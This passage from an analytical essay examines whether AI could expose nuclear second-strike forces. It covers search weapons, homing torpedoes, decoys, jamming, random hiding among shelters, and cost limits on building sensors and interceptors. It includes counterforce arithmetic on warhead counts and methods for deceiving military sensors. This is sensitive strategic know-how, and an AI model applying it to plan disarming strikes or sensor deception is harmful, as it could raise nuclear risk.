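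But the nuclear warheads destroy the launcher when they arrive, while the search weapons may need another half hour to find it. In five minutes, each search weapon could cover only 18 square kilometres, so the attacker would need 112 of them, nearly as many as the nuclear warheads.

A slow search gives the crew time to fire. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, and that leaders would need at least 15 to assess an attack and order retaliation. A half-hour search would lose that speed advantage. The plan Gillen describes for using these weapons against a mobile launcher begins when a satellite detects a missile launch. Such a plan could stop a conventional unit from firing again, but it would be too late to stop a nuclear missile that had already been launched.

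Delivery is also difficult. A LOCAAS could fly less than 200 kilometres, so something else would have to carry it deep into China or Russia. The 2,500 weapons needed for one pass against China's launchers would fill about 13 of the roughly 20 B-2s in the fleet, and the bombers would have to reach widely separated areas at about the same time. Fetter and Sankaran think autonomous vehicles that receive satellite updates could in principle find and track launchers, but stress that aircraft are vulnerable to air defences.

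A long-range ballistic missile would be faster. Nineteen LOCAAS weapons weigh about 850 kilograms, which a large missile could carry, but they would need heat shields and some way to slow down from several kilometres a second. No country is known to have fielded such a weapon, and the defender would probably mistake its launch for a nuclear attack. However they were delivered, the small warheads could wreck a truck in the open but not one deep inside a mountain tunnel.

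### Torpedoes that search

The homing torpedo is the underwater equivalent, and it already exists. American submariners began turning to homing torpedoes before the end of the Second World War, according to Watts (2007) in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*. An unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine that could turn and change depth.

Good guidance could not always make up for a lack of speed. The American Mark 37 torpedo had active sonar that worked within about 900 metres, but the first Soviet nuclear attack submarines could outrun it. The US Navy had to build a faster torpedo, the Mark 48, which reaches about 100 kilometres an hour.

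Suppose a torpedo runs for 40 kilometres and can detect a submarine up to 900 metres away on either side. It can search 72 square kilometres. If a submarine was detected an hour ago and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, five torpedoes can cover everywhere it might be. After six hours it would take nearly 160, and searching the 3 million square kilometres where Russian missile submarines probably patrol would take more than 40,000. Software that doubled the detection range would halve these numbers.

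A torpedo can also wait for its target. The US Navy's now-retired CAPTOR mine was anchored to the seabed and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. Mines like this could guard a strait or the approach to a port, but a missile submarine already on patrol in the open ocean might never pass one.

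## When the hiding side also uses AI

If a better program improves an attacker's sonar by 6 dB, the defender can cancel the gain by making its submarines 6 dB quieter or raising the noise around the attacker's microphones by 6 dB. Better analysis leaves the attacker better off only if the defender responds too weakly or too late. The defender can also use its own AI to design decoys, plan movements and find the vessels hunting its submarines.

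### What the hiding side can do

| Countermeasure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Add false targets that the attacker must check, follow or attack | They must copy every trace the attacker uses |
| Jamming | Raises the noise until the real signal no longer stands out | It reveals that someone is hiding something, and can drown out the defender's own sensors |
| False communications | Put invented units and positions into the messages an attacker intercepts | They must agree with what satellites show |
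| Random movement | Makes past habits useless for prediction | Crews need many places to go |
| Tunnels | Block cameras and radar, and shield launchers from blast | The attacker can watch or bomb the entrances |
| Attacks on sensors | Lengthen the gaps between looks | They may start or widen a war |

Singer and Graham's *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed an opponent's AI junk data. This training doesn't prove that the methods work. Stefanick says Russia has developed ways to disrupt Norway's undersea sensors, and cites a 2021 report that someone had cut the network's cables. He also says a powerful transmitter can jam a radar satellite by drowning out the echoes, while a weaker one can insert false targets into the image if the operators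 know the satellite's position very accurately.

Decoys use up an attacker's weapons or time. By Li's figures, destroying China's 132 intercontinental missile launchers would take at least 1,056 warheads if the launchers were moving at 40 kilometres an hour. One convincing decoy per launcher would double that minimum to 2,112, more than the United States has deployed.

Decoys scattered at sea slow a search only slightly. If the defender spreads 30 decoys over 600,000 square kilometres, an attack submarine that sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour meets one about every 100 hours. If it needs 12 hours to check each one, the search takes 12% longer. A program that could check a contact in one hour would cut the delay to 1%. Decoys help the defender much more if the attacker can't tell them from the real submarine at all, because it then has to follow all 31 contacts instead of only the submarine.

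### Why a more sensitive detector can be easier to fool

Stefanick warned that decoys could deceive a very sensitive magnetic detector. This follows from how quickly a magnet's field fades with distance. A square coil of wire 10 metres on a side, with 100 turns and carrying 100 amps, matches the magnetism of a large missile submarine. A present-day airborne detector could pick up either the coil or the submarine from about 1.2 kilometres.

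A detector 100 times as sensitive can detect the submarine from 5.6 kilometres. But the coil, carrying only 1 amp, now produces an equally strong reading from 1.2 kilometres. The aircraft could distinguish the two by taking more readings as it flies past, because the nearer object's field changes faster. It would have to do this for every wreck and magnetic rock as well as every decoy.

The simplest acoustic decoy plays a looped recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water helps by removing the high frequencies that would distinguish the decoy from a real submarine at long range. A far better detection program might still detect that the recording repeats, or that the sound comes from a single point instead of a 170-metre hull. Generative AI could produce sound that never repeats. Stefanick expects this to be an improvement rather than a revolution, since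 such decoys are already fairly easy to make.

If a decoy and a submarine are equally likely to produce a given recording, even a superintelligence cannot use that recording to tell which one made it. But the decoy has to match the submarine in every signal the attacker records. A loudspeaker that imitates a submarine's sound but not its magnetic field might fool an attacker who relies on sonar, yet fail if the attacker also flew a magnetic detector over it.

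### Does AI help deception more than detection?

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), then researchers at RAND, argue in *Military Deception* that AI may help the hider more than the searcher, contrary to the usual assumption about better information technology. The hiding side knows its own forces, so it can model accurately how they look and sound, while the searching side has to build its model from noisy, incomplete data, some of which the hider may have planted.

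The hiding side might use "fog of war machines", hypothetical programs that plan decoys, fake radio traffic and the placement of real equipment to confuse the other side's analysis. One available technique pits a generator, which makes fake signatures, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The searcher needs genuine examples to catch the fakes, but the hider can spoil those examples by mixing fakes into its ordinary signals.

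Geist developed the argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) attributes to Geist two reasons why more sensor data will not produce a complete picture of the battlefield. First, some of the data may be false, and deciding which data to distrust requires a theory that cannot be derived from the data. The second reason comes from the theory of computation. Many different situations can fit the same data, and finding the right one can take more computing time than anyone has.

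The point about false data is much stronger than the one about computing. As Lin explains, the computing problem has been proven hard only in the worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough, though a wrong assumption can ruin it. A far more capable AI might find better shortcuts, but it would still have to decide whether a radio message was genuine.

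Geist claims that the techniques that might find hidden submarines are also the best tools for defeating the search, according to another review of the book, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. The hider can test a decoy against a program that recognises submarines and keep adjusting it until the program mistakes it for one.

That works only if the hider's test resembles the attacker's program. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied ways to hide objects from military recognition programs by exploiting the programs' flaws. They found many of them impractical, partly because they require so much knowledge of the program. Ordinary deception that does not target AI was often cheaper and more effective, and combining several kinds of sensor further reduced the danger from these attacks. The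 hider knows more than the searcher about its own forces but less about the searcher's detector, which favours decoys that copy the real thing over tricks aimed at a particular program.

Deception is also risky. Geist and Blumenthal warn that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless, and that an attacker can benefit from deception too. For example, it could use false signals to conceal its preparations for a strike. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

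### Protecting submarines near home

Stefanick mainly argues that new undersea technology will protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it will threaten them. His reasons are mostly geographical. A defender can connect seabed sensors to shore by cable, repair them easily and send out drones on short trips. It also has years of recordings from the same waters and knows where its own submarines were at the time, so it can train an AI program on much better data than the attacker can collect.

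The defender can also make its active sonar harder to avoid by using a multistatic system, in which one device sends out the pulse and silent receivers elsewhere pick up the echo. An attack submarine that detects the pulse still cannot tell where the receivers are.

Russia and China are building such networks. Stefanick describes Russia's Harmony project, which reportedly combines active and passive sensors on the seabed, and a separate fixed sonar system, part of which lies 160 kilometres offshore. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. The public accounts do not show how well any of these systems detects a quiet American submarine.

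Russia's Rubin design bureau has also designed a decoy drone, the Surrogat. Rubin says it can imitate a submarine, lay a false trail and search with active sonar, which a hiding submarine would avoid using. The bureau advertises a lithium-ion battery and a range of 1,400 kilometres, or about six days at 10 kilometres an hour, and says the drone could recharge at underwater docking stations. Stefanick says nobody can independently confirm that the drone is operational or reliable.

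Ships and aircraft that guard a bastion are unavailable for other work. Stefanick expects sensors, mines and drones to reduce that burden. His forecast assumes that the United States and its rivals improve their sensors and data processing at roughly the same pace.

### A race between two searches

An attack submarine that searches a bastion also risks running into the defender's sensors. Stefanick treats this as a race between two random searches. Suppose that each hour the defender has a small chance a of detecting the hunter, and the hunter has a small chance b of detecting the missile submarine. In whichever hour the first detection happens, the odds are a to b that the defender makes it. So

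chance that the hunter is found first = a / (a + b).

The rule is exact when a and b are constant detection rates. Koopman derived it for a different case and called the effect "forestalling".

Take a hunter that searches 600,000 square kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour and can detect the missile submarine within 10 kilometres. It sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so b is 200/600,000, or one in 3,000. The defender has 20 seabed sensors, each of which can detect the hunter within 2 kilometres. As the hunter moves, each sensor in effect covers a strip 4 kilometres wide, so a is 20 × 4 × 10/600,000, or one in 750. The chance that the hunter is found first is

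(1/750) / (1/750 + 1/3,000) = 80%.

The 20 sensors together cover only about 0.04% of the area, but they are effective because they can detect the hunter at any point during the search. If the attacker must succeed in all five hunts of this kind, and each has an independent 20% chance of finding its target before the defender finds the hunter, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.03%.

If AI doubles the hunter's detection range, the hunter's chance of being found first falls to 67%. If AI also doubles the range of the defender's sensors, that chance returns to 80%. With the defender's sensors unchanged, the hunter would need 16 times its original range to have an 80% chance of finding the defender first. Under spherical spreading, that requires a gain of about 24 dB, six times what Bossér and colleagues measured.

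An attacker with better intelligence might instead learn where the sensors are and steer around them. Finding the hunter first also isn't enough to stop it, because the defender still has to keep track of it and in peacetime can probably only harass it. But if the hunter finds the missile submarine first and starts to follow it, the missile submarine can lead it past the defender's sensors. During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts called removing such followers "delousing".

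### When only one side has advanced AI

This symmetry depends on the defender having comparable AI, or at least enough time to respond. In an interview with Winter-Levy for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that progress might be too fast for that, and asked whether a sudden breakthrough could briefly expose submarines. Winter-Levy did not rule it out. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that states without comparable AI will strengthen their nuclear forces too slowly.

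A wide gap would hurt the defender most if it did not know how the attacker was finding its forces. Lin observes that defenders have repeatedly answered new threats. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and dropped chaff, strips of material that reflect radar waves. They could do this because they knew about radar. The US Navy, however, kept using compromised cipher keys for 17 years because it did not know that John Walker was selling them to the Soviet Union. Similarly, if an attacker's AI found a previously unknown type of submarine wake in old satellite images, the defender might go on building acoustic decoys that left no such wake and so would not fool the attacker.

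A defender with weaker AI could also test its decoys only against its own inferior detector, so it would not know whether they worked.

Many countermeasures, however, need no AI. A submarine captain can slow down, dive deeper or stop transmitting. Crews can park missile launchers in tunnels or ordinary sheds. These measures reduce several traces at once, including some the defender does not know about, and the defender can use them without understanding the attacker's program. They would not hide every trace, such as the neutrinos from a submarine's reactor.

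### What random hiding guarantees

Choosing a hiding place at random also requires no AI, and a small game shows how much it is worth. A crew hides its launcher in one of n identical shelters. The attacker, who cannot see which one, picks k shelters and destroys them. If the crew draws lots, then whichever k shelters the attacker picks,

chance that the launcher survives = 1 − k/n.

If the crew picks one of 20 shelters at random and the attacker has five warheads, the launcher has a 75% chance of surviving. Even a superintelligent attacker can't improve on this, because any five shelters have the same 25% chance of including the right one. The crew can't improve its odds with a cleverer plan either, because an attacker who picks five shelters at random has a 25% chance of hitting the launcher wherever it hides.

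The guarantee fails if the crew favours one shelter. If it uses that shelter half the time and the others equally often, an attacker who notices the pattern can raise the chance of destroying the launcher from 25% to about 61%. A more intelligent attacker can therefore gain against careless crews, but choosing shelters by rolling dice would remove this advantage.

The odds favour the hider even more when the attacker must destroy a whole force. If each of China's 132 intercontinental launchers had its own set of 20 shelters, and the attacker could destroy 19 in every set, the chance of destroying all 132 launchers would be only about 0.1%. The attack would take 2,508 warheads at one per shelter.

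In the game, the shelters look alike, the draw stays secret and the launcher leaves no trace on its way in. These conditions are hard to meet in practice. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, with dummies in the rest. The dummies had to resemble the missiles so closely that no sensor could reveal which shelters held real ones, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

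A more intelligent attacker would look for cases where these conditions fail. If it noticed in satellite images that 12 of the 20 shelters had no fresh tyre tracks, it could aim its five warheads at five of the other eight, and the launcher's chance of surviving would fall from 75% to 37.5%. The crew could bring that chance back to 75% by driving an empty truck to every shelter.

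## Using AI to design and build more hardware

Decoys, tunnels and seabed sensors all raise the number of satellites, drones and weapons that an attacker needs. Pimpale accepts that the number is large, but argues that AI could make the hardware cheap enough to build anyway. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth. His argument has four premises:

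1. What prevents a disarming strike today is the cost of the hardware, not physics.
2. Intellectual labour accounts for much of the cost of aerospace hardware, which is most of what the attacker would need.
3. AI can do most of that labour.
4. A rival without comparable AI would go on paying today's prices.

If all four hold, the attacker can outbuild whatever the rival adds.

Cost seems to be the main obstacle to tracking trucks. It explains less of the difficulty of tracking submarines, because more radar satellites would not help if slow, deep submarines leave no wake at the surface.

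To estimate the share of intellectual labour, Pimpale uses the published accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers and analysis, plus propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Sales, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts and compliance |
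| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, manufacturing and test engineers, materials and bought-in parts |

The price of bought-in parts can also include a lot of intellectual labour. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and qualification testing, and the maker has to recover that cost from a small number of sales. Pimpale expects larger savings on defence equipment, because it involves more paperwork and needs staff with security clearances.

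He also cites an index of how exposed each industry is to AI, on which aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. This is some evidence that AI can help with the work, but the index doesn't measure how much AI would save.

### How far costs would fall

Research and administration together make up about 49% of spending at one of the two companies and 69% at the other. Suppose AI makes 60% of a satellite's cost nine-tenths cheaper and leaves the rest alone. The new cost, as a share of the old, is

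0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The satellite costs 54% less, so the attacker can buy just over twice as many for the same money, which is far short of ten times as many.

| Share of cost that AI can automate | Cost after a nine-tenths cut in that share | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 19% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |

Even if AI did the intellectual labour for free, the cost of hardware would fall tenfold only if that labour made up 90% of the cost.

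Pimpale could get closer by assuming that the saving repeats all the way down the supply chain, as the star tracker suggests. Suppose that at every company in the chain, 60% of the cost is intellectual labour, 20% is parts from other such companies, and 20% is physical work and raw materials. If C is the new cost as a share of the old, then

C = 0.06 + 0.20C + 0.20,

which gives C = 0.325, or about three times cheaper. To reach a tenth, physical work and materials would have to become nine-tenths cheaper too. That could happen through better robots, or through designs that need fewer and simpler parts. Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, so most of the extra saving would have to come from the designs.

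Mass production would also lower the cost of each unit, but it would reduce how much AI saves per unit, because the design cost would be spread over more of them. Suppose a satellite costs $1 billion to design and $1 million each to build. If the attacker builds 100, they cost $11 million each, and cutting the design cost by 90% lowers that to $2 million. If the attacker builds 100,000, they cost $1.01 million each, and the same cut saves less than 1%. Rocket Lab and Firefly build rockets in small numbers, so their accounts probably overstate what cheaper engineering would save an attacker that needed thousands of identical satellites or drones.

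### Cost-exchange ratios

A cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to counter it. The idea comes from Cold War arguments about missile defence. According to Pimpale, a first strike would probably miss some launchers, so the attacker would need missile defence to shoot down whatever they fired. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles would win a spending race. If interceptors cost $100,000, the attacker would win.

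But cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile costs, and a 54% saving would leave it at $4.6 million. The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale puts the chance that one of America's present interceptors stops a warhead at 55%. If their failures are independent, America would need six of them for a 99% chance of stopping one warhead.

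In his longer essay, Pimpale suggests putting about 100,000 small interceptors in orbit for roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Most of them would be out of range at any moment. If one in 1,000 is close enough to hit a missile as it climbs, and each missile takes four interceptors, the 100 within reach could stop 25 missiles, enough for one surviving submarine that carries 20. But each additional missile that could be fired from the same waters would require 4,000 more interceptors, costing $800 million. That is far more than a missile costs, even at the low interceptor price he expects AI to make possible.

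Pimpale describes a series of moves and countermoves over mobile launchers. The defender could hide remote roads from radar with tunnels of metal mesh, and add opaque fabric to block cameras. The attacker could respond with satellites whose lasers detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, but detecting one truck from orbit would take much more sensitive equipment than exists today. The defender would then have to seal and ventilate the tunnels, or switch to electric launchers. Pimpale argues that these measures would turn a cheap force into an expensive one. He is right about sealed tunnels and electric launchers, but a few hundred miles of mesh would probably cost much less than the satellites needed to defeat it.

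A rival's costs might also fall. Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available AI models that are several years behind the best. If those models made a missile 30% cheaper while the attacker's interceptors became 54% cheaper, the ratio in his example would improve only from 10 to about 6.6.

### Amdahl's law

The cost calculation has the same form as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster,

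overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S is. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI could address 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of 10. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would limit it to about 1.4, because airlines and manufacturers would still need prototypes, thousands of hours of tests, regulatory approval and new production lines.

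Pimpale accepts the law and writes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up a programme, because people could not run experiments fast enough to keep it supplied with results.

Faster design work does not shorten sea trials. At the speed and range quoted for the American Orca drone, one full-range trial takes 33 days. If the designers need ten trials, and each depends on what went wrong in the last, the drone must spend 330 days at sea. Ten drones could run the trials simultaneously, but then the designers could not use one trial's result to improve the drone for the next, and the programme would have to pay for nine more drones.

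In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) makes this argument about research in general. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. How much researchers can do in parallel depends on their tools for dividing up the work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line.

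Better simulators are the most promising way around Amdahl's law, because they can replace some sea trials with computation. If a simulator predicted a drone's behaviour well enough for two trials to replace ten, the time at sea would fall by four-fifths.

Simulation does less to reduce the cost of materials and launches. At $2,000 a kilogram, launching a 50-kilogram interceptor into orbit would use up half of Pimpale's $200,000. AI could design a lighter interceptor or a cheaper rocket, but someone would still have to buy the materials and build it.

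Duraisamy acknowledges that the fractions may change as AI improves. The limit set by Amdahl's law therefore applies only to a particular way of running a programme, and a superior intelligence might find another way that needs fewer physical steps.

### Evidence from AI companies

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from the companies that build it. The most detailed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group that spent 11 weeks examining the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the study found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

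Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the evaluators analyse the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

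These results support the premise that AI can do a lot of technical work, and also show how much experiments matter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress may take about ten times as much research labour, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Her simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, as the square-root rule for analysis and sensing did. With experiments held constant, ten times the labour then produces new algorithms about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. If labour had a weight of only 30%, as it might in a programme that depends more on physical tests, ten times the labour would make progress about twice as fast.

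In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five AI researchers similarly thought that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even if AI supplied 900 times as much cognitive labour. But Cotra also thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each better model helps to build the next.

Software research is unusually easy for AI to accelerate. Experiments run on computers, and many are scored automatically. A failed run wastes some computing time, whereas a failed sea trial can lose a drone. Code also provides a written record of programmers' work. Much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten, and Pimpale concedes that this makes it hard to train AI on. He considers mass production of the sensors a bigger uncertainty than the science behind them. Anthropic's doubling may therefore overstate what today's AI could do for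 a satellite factory, although METR found no obvious reason the acceleration should stop within the next year.

### The Orca's delays

An attacker would need many vehicles like the Orca, which Boeing is developing for the US Navy. O'Connor reports that in July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed the Orca's five-year delay on repeated setbacks.

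Some of America's trouble with large underwater drones looks like a failure of thinking. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor that Washington has a "stop/start/re-start/stop" approach to them. Better planning might have prevented some of this, though officials can ignore good advice from an AI as easily as from a human adviser.

Other causes are physical. Jones says crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses a lot of a drone's space and energy. Morgan Bazilian of the Colorado School of Mines says the United States and its allies lack a robust industrial base for maritime drones. AI could help design a better power system or plan a factory, but people would still have to build and test them.

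We can't tell from the Orca's delay how much AI would have helped, because "repeated setbacks" could mean anything from bad management to a faulty battery. The delay is better evidence that money and engineering talent are not enough, since the United States has plenty of both and the Orca is still late.

### More hardware at a lower price

An attacker who uses greater intelligence to produce more sensors and weapons still relies on that hardware, so the intelligence complements the hardware rather than substituting for it.

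The search described earlier shows how this differs from substitution. In that search, an attacker needs 6,747 vessels for a 95% chance of finding one submarine in 10 million square kilometres within a day. The example assumes that each vessel costs $50 million, and the last two rows also assume that better analysis adds 12 dB to the sonar, three times the published gain.

| | Vessels needed | Total cost |
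|---|---|---|
| Today's costs and sonar | 6,747 | $337 billion |
| Vessels 54% cheaper | 6,747 | $155 billion |
| Vessels ten times cheaper | 6,747 | $34 billion |
| Better sonar analysis | 1,687 | $84 billion |
| Better sonar analysis and vessels 54% cheaper | 1,687 | $39 billion |

Only better analysis reduces the number of vessels needed. Combined with a modest saving on construction, it brings the total cost close to what it would be with a tenfold construction saving alone. But the United States has only about 50 attack submarines, so in every row of the table it would have to build almost the whole fleet.
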